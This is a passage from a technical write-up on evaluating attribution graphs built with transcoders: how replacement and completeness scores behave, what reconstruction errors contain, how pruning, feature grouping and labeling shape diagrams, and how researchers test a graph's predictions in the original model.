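These scores are well above the 0.61 and 0.80 of Anthropic's example, although the CLT-Forge transcoders leave 20 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained and Anthropic's had an error of only 11.5 percent. This is weak evidence that the CLT-Forge transcoders are better, because the models and prompts differ and Anthropic's two scores come from a single prompt. Making a transcoder less sparse, so that more features are active, also tends to raise its replacement score and makes the graph harder to read. The scores are most informative for comparing transcoders of similar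 sparsity on the same model and prompts.

### Where the measures disagree

Draye and colleagues train their transcoders to reduce reconstruction error, which they use as a proxy for the replacement score. When they tried to optimize the score directly, the results were unstable and noisy. The proxy works fairly well within one type of transcoder. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations tested many variants for a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. They found that the two measures were highly correlated, but that in some designs a lower error did not bring a higher score.

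A skip transcoder adds a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. On GPT-2, this connection lowered the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, but it generally made the replacement score worse, except at very high sparsity. The connection carries forward whatever is in the residual stream, including the errors of earlier layers. All of this can help reduce the reconstruction error, but only the part that came from earlier features counts toward the replacement score.

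A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee more accurate edges. Der and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder to represent both whole turns and single tokens, and its error on single tokens was slightly higher than an ordinary one's, at 0.167 against 0.162. They then changed features inside the original model and compared the effects with the edge weights. Of the three types of autoencoder they tested, the combined one's edge weights had the strongest linear correlation with the effects, while the ordinary one's had the strongest rank correlation.

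KL divergence and the replacement score gave conflicting results in an experiment in the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers further trained skip transcoders for GPT-2, partly to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. They hoped this would reduce the role of error nodes in the graphs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
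| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions improved, with KL divergence falling by about 40 percent, but the graphs became slightly less complete. The transcoders may have learned to compensate for one another's errors. That would improve the final prediction but would not make the graph more complete, because an attribution graph measures each transcoder's error separately, on clean input. The drop in the replacement score is small, and the researchers suggest that giving more weight to reconstruction might have avoided it. Even so, the lower KL divergence did not improve the graphs, so it is a poor indicator of how much of a graph the features cover.

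### What "explains 80 percent" can mean

A statement that a graph explains 80 percent of a model's behavior could refer to explained variance, the replacement score, the completeness score or the share of influence left after pruning. In the three-node chain above, "explains 56 percent" and "explains 81 percent" would both be defensible. Scores with the same name can also be calculated differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the versions from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. These versions count only the features that an analyst has put into groups, so a feature outside the groups lowers the score even if the transcoder captured it perfectly.

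A replacement score of 0.8 means that, with the attention patterns fixed, 80 percent of the path strength leading to the output starts at the prompt and runs only through features. The remaining 20 percent can still determine the answer. Suppose token X receives 8.0 from features and 2.0 from errors, while token Y receives 8.5 from features and 1.0 from errors. The model predicts X because its logit is 10.0 and Y's is 9.5, and features supply 80 percent of X's logit. But with the features alone, Y would have the higher logit, so the graph does not explain why the model predicts X.

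The score describes paths through the replacement model, so a high score does not establish that the original model has the same features or takes the same steps. Other evaluations have also turned out to be weak evidence about features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with sparse autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values. On several common evaluations, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones.

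A high average score over ordinary text can hide prompts on which the method fails, so flagging those prompts requires a score for each one. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write malware that was worded in scrambled capitals and misspellings. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They use the scores to compare training methods and to flag prompts that their transcoders handle badly, rather than as quantities to maximize.

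## What the reconstruction error contains

The replacement and completeness scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, but not what the error vectors contain. The error vectors might be noise that has little effect on the output and that an analyst could ignore. They might contain steps of the computation for which the transcoder has no features. Or they might arise because the transcoder assigns the wrong activations to features it does have.

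Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, whose error is the original activation minus the reconstructed one. Many of these autoencoders reconstruct the whole residual stream, while a transcoder's error is in the output of one MLP layer, so the findings may not fully apply to transcoders.

### Comparing errors with random changes

If the error were noise, moving an activation the same distance in a random direction should change the model's predictions about as much. Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small in 2024 by replacing activations with their reconstructions and, separately, moving the original activations an equal distance in random directions. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did, measured by KL divergence. For attention layer outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

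The residual-stream errors were clearly not random noise, but comparing them with random perturbations may have made them look stranger than they are. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim in which the gap disappeared when the researchers moved activations along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. A random direction probably has little effect on later layers, while the difference between two real activations follows directions that the model uses. The errors seem to follow such directions too, but that does not establish that they contain missing steps, since a wrong value for a feature already in the dictionary would also lie along a direction the model uses.

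### Predictable and unpredictable error

Engels and colleagues split the error into two parts by asking how much of it a linear function of the activation could predict. If $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, they fitted a matrix $B$ so that

$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

The product $Bx$ is the linear error, and whatever remains is the nonlinear error.

Missing features should mostly produce linear error, meaning error that a matrix can compute from the activation. If an activation consists of two numbers and the dictionary (the autoencoder's set of features) has no feature for the second, the error is always the second number. If the dictionary instead has a feature for that number but sets any value below 1.5 to zero, the error equals the number when it is below 1.5 and is zero otherwise, which no matrix can compute.

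Engels and colleagues tested this on two sizes of Gemma 2 and on Llama 3.1 8B, fitting on 150,000 activations and testing on 97,000 others. Depending on the autoencoder, the linear function explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors. It explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in their squared lengths, so the size of an error is much easier to predict than its direction. Shi and colleagues caution that the 15 to 72 percent figures are averages over coordinates, which may differ from the share of the total error explained. They also point out that an error can be predictable without being interpretable.

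The linear and nonlinear parts of the error seem to differ slightly. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of one autoencoder's error. The one trained on linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent. Features learned from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These results are fairly weak evidence that the linear part contains more features that the original autoencoder had not learned. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

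The nonlinear error may arise because the encoder picks the wrong features or gives them the wrong values. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but used a slower search to find a better combination of the same number of features for each activation. The search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. This is evidence against poor encoding as the main cause, although the search was greedy and may have missed better combinations.

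They also tried to predict the error from the reconstructions of the components just before it. The predictions explained between 6 and 10 percent of the total error. In principle, an analyst could use them to give an error node some incoming edges, but around nine tenths of the error would still have no identified source.

### What happens to a circuit without its errors

Even an error that is small on average could matter for a particular task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the features and errors that the small language model Pythia-70M uses to match verbs to their subjects. Their autoencoders covered attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and left 1 to 15 percent of the variance unexplained. They treated each error, like each feature, as a possible node in a circuit.

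To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb form. If $m(C)$ is that preference, $m(M)$ the full model's, and $m(\emptyset)$ the preference with every node averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the full model's performance. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors, performance fell severely, and adding more features to the circuit could not fully restore it. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which selects circuit nodes by a different method, found the same pattern.

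The difference is unsurprising, because a residual-stream error contains whatever the autoencoder missed from all the earlier layers combined. Attribution graphs like those of Ameisen and colleagues have only MLP errors, so the milder result is more relevant to them, though it was still a loss of performance on a simple grammatical task.

The errors could not do the task alone either. Removing a few important features eliminated the model's performance even when Marks and colleagues left every error in place. The features and the residual-stream errors therefore each carried a necessary part of the computation for this task. However, removing errors at many layers also gives later layers inputs they never receive in normal use, which may account for some of the resulting loss in performance.

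### Errors that cancel the features' mistakes

Some of the error may come from how the dictionary switches features on and off. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token. When Li set one feature to zero, the set of active features in the autoencoder one layer later changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases across five public pairs of autoencoders.

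A feature that enters the set jumps from zero to about the cutoff score, even if its score hardly moved. Suppose the model's activation rises from 10.0 to 10.2, but a new feature raises the reconstruction from 9.5 to 10.5. The error must then fall from 0.5 to −0.3 to make up the difference. In the real autoencoders, at the median, the features that entered or left changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation changed, and the change in the error cancelled the excess.

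Holding the reconstruction error fixed at its value from before an intervention can make a prediction worse. On the verb task in Pythia-70M, Li put predicted feature activations into the model while keeping the old error. One method predicted which features would become active or inactive, and the other assumed that the same features stayed active. The first method predicted the features far more accurately but the output less accurately. Its output predictions were off by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the second method and 0.237 for predicting no change at all.

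This test covered one task and one pair of autoencoders. In an autoencoder with no cutoff above zero, the features that switched on or off accounted for very little of the change. Many transcoders use JumpReLU features, which jump at a threshold, so I expect some of the same cancellation there.

### A refusal that the graph could not trace

Error nodes can also hide almost all of the relevant computation, as in the graph for the disguised malware request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the model's reply, but tracing them back toward the request ended at the error nodes on the disguised words. Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised, because the prompt was very different from typical text, so the transcoder was likely to predict the MLP outputs badly.

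The errors here probably contained something important, since the refusal presumably depended on what the model computed from those words. But the graph can't distinguish between at least two explanations. The model may have refused because of what the request meant, or because the text looked deliberately garbled. Sending it a harmless request with the same disguise would help tell them apart, because the model should refuse that request only if the second explanation is right.

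### What should happen as the dictionary grows

Different causes of error would lead to different results in a larger dictionary trained on the same kind of text with the same number of features active at a time.

| Cause | Effect of a larger dictionary | What else should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few features | Error falls steadily | Little else |
| Rare concepts | Error falls slowly and stays on the same tokens | More text about those concepts |
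| Curved structure | Error falls as more features cover the curve | Features with several dimensions |
| Dense structure | Error levels off | More active features per token |
| Unusual inputs | Error on those inputs changes little | Training on similar inputs |
| Poor fitting | Error may change little | Better training methods |

Rare concepts are hard to learn because they contribute little to the average error during training. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known directions and a dictionary of 3,200 features. When some directions occurred much more often than others, the dictionary explained 71 percent of the variance but closely matched only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent.

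Curved structure arises when a model represents something like the days of the week as points on a circle. A dictionary can cover the circle with many separate features. If eight evenly spaced features of length 1 represent a circle of radius 1, the farthest point on the circle is 0.39 from the nearest feature. With 16 features, the distance is 0.20. The error keeps shrinking as features are added, so curvature alone does not limit how small it can get, but the dictionary uses many features to represent one simple shape.

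Dense structure involves many directions at once, and a few active features cannot capture it however many the dictionary has to choose from. For layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 model, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of features. By this formula, going from about 16,000 features to a million reduces the unexplained share from 31 to 22 percent, and no dictionary would get it below 18.6 percent. Dense structure would explain such a floor. Shi and colleagues stress, however, that the floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested and not a proven limit on every method.

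Larger dictionaries also reconstructed poorly mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a large autoencoder's error quite well. Rare concepts and dense structure explain this about equally well, so the growth curve alone cannot identify the cause.

### Checking the errors in a particular graph

An analyst can start by adding up the influence of the error nodes at each token and layer. Errors concentrated on a rare name or a misspelled word suggest missing features or an unusual input, while errors spread evenly over ordinary words suggest dense structure or poor fitting. Comparing the error on each token with the error on the same token in other prompts also helps. In the first few layers of the larger Gemma 2 model, Engels and colleagues found that the token's identity predicted the size of the error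 better than the activation did.

The amount of error may be useful even when its content is unknown. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives a classifier the total and average influence of a graph's error nodes to help it detect mistakes in a model's written reasoning. The classifier also receives many other statistics, including node counts and feature activations, so its accuracy alone does not show how much the error nodes contribute.

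Removing an error from the original model tests whether it matters for the output. Setting the error to zero removes everything in it, while setting it to its average over similar prompts keeps what those prompts have in common. If only setting it to zero does much harm, the error probably carries something general to the task rather than specific to the prompt. The follow-ups to Gurnee's work suggest also trying other changes of the same size, including some along differences between real activations.

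Swapping errors between two prompts is more informative. Marks and colleagues measured a node's effect by giving it the value it has on a paired prompt, such as "The teachers" in place of "The teacher." Suppose the model's preference for "are" over "is" is −3 on the singular prompt and +3 on the plural one. If swapping in one error vector from the plural prompt raises the preference from −3 to −1, that vector carries information about grammatical number, and swapping it alone produces a third of the full difference.

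The information might still be left over from a known feature. If the transcoder gives a plural feature only 90 percent of its proper activation, the other 10 percent goes into the error. Swapping the error will then affect the verb even though no step is missing. An analyst can check for this by comparing the error's direction with the decoder vectors of the active features. Engels and colleagues made a related check because the reconstructions for Gemma 2 were about 10 percent too short. If the linear error had only compensated for this shrinkage, it would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation. The similarity was about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction, so shrinkage did not fully explain the linear error.

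An analyst can test how an error affects the output by removing the error and then restoring a later feature to its original value. If the output does not recover, the error must also act through something else. If the output does recover, the error may have acted through that feature, but restoring a strong feature can also offset the effect of removing the error along another path.

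## Pruning, grouping and labeling the graph

Even where the transcoders leave little error, a raw attribution graph is too large to read, because a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Analysts remove the less influential nodes, combine features that seem to do the same job, and name the resulting groups. Published diagrams show the result, so they omit much more than the error nodes.

### Pruning by influence

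Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph using the influence scores described earlier, which add up the strength of all the paths from a node to the output. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output.
2. Keep nodes from the top of the ranking until they hold 80 percent of the summed influence.
3. Recalculate the influences in the smaller graph, and score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence.
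4. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they hold 98 percent of the total.

Pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The researchers call the two pruning thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

The graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", has four published versions. Every removed node counts as error in the completeness scores.

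| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node removed. Pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, or about 0.004 per node, ten times as much. The loss in completeness per node rises at every step, so these figures contain no natural stopping point.

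The sum behind the threshold counts each path once for every node on it, so a graph pruned at 80 percent does not necessarily keep 80 percent of the behavior. Pruning can also hide error. In the three-node chain from the discussion of scores, feature F2 has an influence of 0.80, F1 and the token have 0.56 each, and the two error nodes have 0.24 and 0.20. The published pseudocode ranks error nodes together with features, so a threshold of 85 percent would keep F2, F1 and the token and drop both error nodes. The pruned graph would show an unbroken path from the token to the output, although 44 percent of the input to the output still traces back to errors.

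Ranking nodes one at a time also makes pruning more likely to remove mechanisms that are spread over many weak features. A hundred features with an influence of 0.002 each have twice the combined influence of a single feature with 0.1, but pruning removes them first.

The diagrams researchers discuss in their papers are usually much smaller than the pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but "boring," such as features indicating that the prompt is a math problem. Omitting these parts is a sensible way to explain a mechanism, but readers then cannot tell how much is missing.

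Scores do exist for one well-known diagram, which shows how Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin." A human annotator put 21 features into five groups. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) report a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30 for the diagram. The replacement score means that about 70 percent of the path strength from the prompt to the answer passes through at least one node that the diagram omits.

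### Why analysts group features

Single features are often too specific to serve as steps in an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder leaves the analyst with more grouping to do, even though it reduces the error.

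The usual remedy is the supernode, a set of features that the analyst treats as one unit. For example, on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for completing the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so combining them loses little information.

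Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, "depending on the facet which is important for the claim" they are making. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors and by the graph's edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

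Grouping features by a criterion chosen to suit the claim is partly circular. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball," one supernode contains features for "Michael," for Michael Jordan, for other celebrities, and for Jordan together with unrelated things. One of these features is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The researchers include such features if they share something relevant to the prompt, but an analyst already needs some idea of the mechanism to decide what is relevant. Giving the other celebrities their own supernode would show how much of the answer depends on recognizing Jordan in particular, which the combined supernode cannot show.

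Grouping also changes the arrows. If $A_{ts}$ is the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, and $e_t$ is the share that comes from outside $t$'s own group, the edge from group $S$ to group $T$ is

$$A_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} e_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} e_t}$$

Suppose $T$ has two features. One takes 0.6 of its input from $S$ and nothing from its own group, so its weight is 1. The other takes 0.1 from $S$ and 0.8 from the first feature, so its weight is 0.2. The edge from $S$ to $T$ is (0.6 + 0.02) / 1.2, or about 0.52. If the analyst puts the second feature in a separate group, the features and the weights between them stay the same, but the edge from $S$ to $T$ becomes 0.6 and the diagram gains an extra step with an edge of 0.8.

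### Automated grouping

Grouping and labeling one graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours, and several projects have tried to automate it. *ADAG* compares the original model's neurons by their attribution profiles. A neuron's profile records how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to the logits of the leading output tokens.

For each pair of neurons, the software calculates one similarity for inputs and another for outputs, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

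$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 get a combined score of only 0.18. If they respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, they score zero. The software averages this score over the prompts on which both neurons appear, then clusters the neurons. With 64 clusters, almost none of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3 percent for k-means, a standard clustering method.

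On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Setting the cluster labeled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. The result fits the label, although most of the other clusters had little effect when removed one at a time. The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for questions about capitals and 20 for a study of medical advice.

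Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, groups and labels features by how they behave on related prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them in similar wording. The software then records where each feature is most active. One feature in the Dallas graph peaked on "is," "as" and "the" in the new prompts, usually just before "capital," and the software labeled it "Say (capital)." In the original prompt it had peaked on "is," which made it look like a detector for that word. Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles, and features with the same role and name form a supernode.

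The rules grouped 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Both scores are well above the human diagram's, as expected with over twenty times as many features. The scores depend only on which features the analyst includes, so shuffling the 458 features among the eight groups would not change them.

To test the groups themselves, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma answer "Austin" when asked about a city in another state. They suppressed that state's features and amplified the Texas ones. For each of the 49 other states, they searched for an amplification strength that worked. For the versions with labeled groups, they also tried seven combinations of groups and used the best one.

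| Source of the Texas features | States redirected to "Austin" (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 40 |
| Human diagram | 38 |
| Most influential features, unlabeled (best version) | 6 |
| Human diagram with its labels shuffled | 0 |

The shuffled version used the same features as the human diagram, so the labels carry information about what the features do. But two very different groupings, one with hundreds of features and one with about twenty, worked about equally well, so success in such a test cannot show that a particular grouping is the right one.

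The method also works better on some tasks than others. With its own groups on both sides, it redirected 72.8 percent of all pairs of states, but only 18.9 percent of pairs in a similar task about painters' first names. Random features redirected about 1 percent in each task. Changing any of the main cutoffs in the rules by 10 percent changed the roles of at most 1.5 percent of features, so the exact values matter little. The number of roles is more doubtful, since statistical methods for finding natural clusters in the same data gave between 8 and 13.

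A simpler approach is to have a language model group the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from the texts that activate it, then sort the descriptions into named groups. This cost roughly 5 to 60 cents per graph. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the model produced a group for the unstated state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the model had not grouped them.

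The language model's instructions spell out choices that human analysts often leave unstated. The goal is a graph that "highlights the main intent and meaning of the prompt." The language model should discard groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted output, and keep intermediate reasoning steps. These instructions are reasonable for making a graph readable, but they favor the expected explanation. If Gemma got an answer right because of an irrelevant cue, the features for that cue would probably end up in "Ungrouped."

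### Labels that fit the examples but not the feature

Analysts can label a feature using the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Analysts usually can't check a label against every input it might apply to, but the team could do so for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, because there are only 10,000. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all of them and plotted where each feature was active.

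The plots showed many mistakes in the labels the researchers had given features from text examples alone. They had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit the examples because the number that followed always ended in 5. The researchers had also confused features for approximate size at different scales, and had trouble distinguishing features that respond to only a few inputs from features that seem to because those inputs are common in the text.

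The two labels for the 6-and-9 feature make the same prediction for 36 + 59 but different ones for 37 + 58. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, the correct label covers 200 of the 10,000 sums and the wrong one covers 1,000. The error would appear only when someone applied the explanation to a different prompt from the one under study.

The wrong label also hides a step. A feature that reads the two numbers directly has a preactivation $h$ that is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, so

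$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold, so at least one term on the right must too. The feature is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5. So no feature can detect a sum in general in a single step, and the transcoder needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits. Labeling one of these a sum feature hides the intermediate step in the diagram.

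Most subjects have no set of examples comparable to the 10,000 sums. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse for a subject like refusal, which may have dozens of features with slightly different meanings.

### What automated label scores test

Patel and colleagues scored groups from 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma. In the feature detection test, a language model receives a description of the group and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one that belongs in the group. In the text detection test, it receives ten passages and must pick the five that activate features in the group.

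| | Feature detection (%) | Text detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 66.6 | 81.8 |
| Automated groups | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| Random groups | 22.1 | 54.7 |
| Chance | 10 | 50 |

Feature detection compares one description with others, so it measures whether the group's name agrees with its members' labels. The score can be high even if all the labels share the same mistake. Feature detection also favors groups that someone formed by sorting descriptions, whereas a human annotator may have grouped two features because of their edges.

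The wrong answers were probably also easier to reject for the automated groups. They came from ungrouped features in the same graph. The human annotators grouped about 34 features per graph, compared with 208 for the full automated method, so the features they left ungrouped must have included many that were closely related to their groups. When Patel and colleagues limited the automated method to the 50 most influential features, its feature detection score fell to 80.8 percent.

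Text detection comes closer to testing the label, but its result also depends on which wrong passages are included. A language model told that a feature means "sums ending in 5" would easily pick out passages containing 36 + 59 from passages about geography. It would make mistakes only if some of the wrong passages contained other sums ending in 5, such as 37 + 58.

*ADAG* scores a label by asking a language model to predict, from the label alone, how much each token contributed to a cluster or how much the cluster contributed to each output. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. For groups that humans selected in the Dallas circuit, labels written by a language model averaged 0.774 for inputs and 0.812 for outputs, compared with 0.779 and 0.648 for a human expert's labels. The language model's figures are for the best of 20 attempts at each label, which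 gives it some advantage in the comparison.

A label can predict well on the chosen prompts and still misdescribe a cluster's role. In *ADAG*'s study of medical advice, prompts about taking leftover pills sometimes led Llama to give harmful answers. The software labeled one cluster "urgent medication reminders," and setting that cluster to zero eliminated the harmful answers. But the researchers think the cluster handles following instructions in general, which would explain the result equally well.

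### From a raw graph to a diagram

The final diagram for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" is easy to follow, but producing it from the raw graph took at least eight decisions. In the diagram, "Digital," "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying the word's first letter in the right position. These features lead to "say DAG," while others indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

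| Decision | What the analysts chose | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Its size and sparsity | How specific the features are and how much becomes error |
| Output | The token "DAG" | Which features count as influential |
| Pruning | 80 percent of node influence and 98 percent of edge influence by default | Whether weak features appear |
| Selection | The paths from words to letters and the acronym features | What the diagram leaves out as uninteresting |
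| Grouping | Six features in "say D_" but only one in "say _A" | The number of steps and the size of each arrow |
| Naming | "Say D_," with a blank for the other letter | How far the explanation seems to extend to other acronyms |
| Arrows | The connections that matter to the account | Whether the paths look separate |
| Missing parts | Attributing the small role of "National" to attention, as a hypothesis | Whether a gap looks like a finding |

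Most of these choices are easy to defend on this prompt. The names are the hardest to defend, because "say D_" suggests that the same features would help with any acronym in which D comes next, and one prompt cannot establish that.

### Checking the analyst's choices

Blind relabeling is an easy way to check the feature labels. A colleague who has not seen the prompt or the proposed explanation labels the features from their activating texts, including weak activations and near misses such as 37 + 58. Patel and colleagues' method gives the language model the original prompt when it describes each feature, and instructs it to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity. Relabeling without the prompt and comparing the two sets of labels would show how much the prompt influences them.

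Analysts can also repeat the analysis at several pruning thresholds. If the main path appears in a graph of 27 nodes and still dominates in one of 137, the threshold probably did not create it. If a competing path appears only in the larger graph, the diagram should include it or the text should mention it.

A second analyst can independently group the features in the same pruned graph. Comparing the two groupings shows, for each pair of features, whether both analysts put them together, both kept them apart, or disagreed. Some disagreement is harmless because different groupings can work equally well. Disagreement matters most for features whose placement would add or remove a step.

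Researchers can score the diagram they publish, counting every omitted feature as error. To avoid penalizing the diagram for leaving out the "boring" parts, they could follow a suggestion by Ameisen and colleagues and compare a family of similar prompts, setting aside the features that are active on all of them. Reporting the score with and without those features would separate background the analyst left out from other omissions.

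## Testing a graph's predictions in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, even after analysts carefully prune, group and label it. It is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it there. To do this, researchers change a feature's activity in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. For example, if the graph has a strong path from features for Texas to the answer "Austin," weakening those features in the original model should make "Austin" less likely.

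### Constrained patching

The original model has no transcoder features to turn up or down. Researchers instead change its MLP outputs by the amount that the feature would have contributed. To multiply the activation of feature $s$ by a factor $M$, they replace the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ at each layer in a chosen range with

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell}$$

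where $a_s$ is the feature's activation on the prompt and $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer. A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution. A factor of −1 reverses it, which is twice as large a change as removing it. For a supernode, researchers add up the changes for all its features.

Ameisen and colleagues call their procedure constrained patching. It has four steps:

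1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature or supernode, a factor and a range of layers.
3. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs within the range at their recorded values plus the change, and all attention patterns at their recorded values.
4. Let the MLPs after the range respond as usual, then measure the later features and the logits.

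Holding the outputs fixed within the range avoids counting an effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of what layer 3 does may be a response to layer 2. If researchers changed layer 2, let layer 3 respond and then added the feature's own change at layer 3, they would apply some of the effect twice. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features within the range so that they can respond, but it repeatedly encodes and decodes activations, which lets errors accumulate.

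The range also determines how much researchers can learn from a test. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C promotes token X. If the edge from A to B is 1.2 and the range extends to the layer where B reads its input, removing A lowers B's preactivation by 1.2 almost automatically, an effect that Ameisen and colleagues say comes "for free." The researchers inserted that change themselves, and with attention frozen its path to B is nearly linear. They learn more from checking whether C and X also fall, because that depends on how the original model's own MLPs respond.

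### The Dallas case

Lindsey and colleagues used this procedure to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin." The graph contained two routes to the answer, one that first identifies the state as Texas and one that uses a memorized link between Dallas and Austin. In the first route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features.

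The researchers finished labeling and grouping the features before measuring any effects. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital," the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

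For the best-known test, the researchers built a second graph from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found its features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento." Other swaps also produced the matching capital, but some, where the new place was not a US state, needed a stronger injection. The researchers suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit.

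The swap is good evidence that some representation of the state helps produce the answer, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect "Sacramento." The evidence also comes from the original model's output. Lindsey and colleagues consider this the most important kind of validation because outputs are simple to interpret and free of patching artifacts.

But the swap does not measure how much of the normal answer depends on the Texas step. A strong enough injection can override the memorized shortcut, however much the model usually relies on it. The California features might also promote "Sacramento" by simple association, without the model looking up a capital. The effect of inhibiting "say a capital" counts against this, but a more direct test would be to inject the same features into a prompt that asks for the state's largest city. If the model uses them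 to represent the state, it should answer "Los Angeles."

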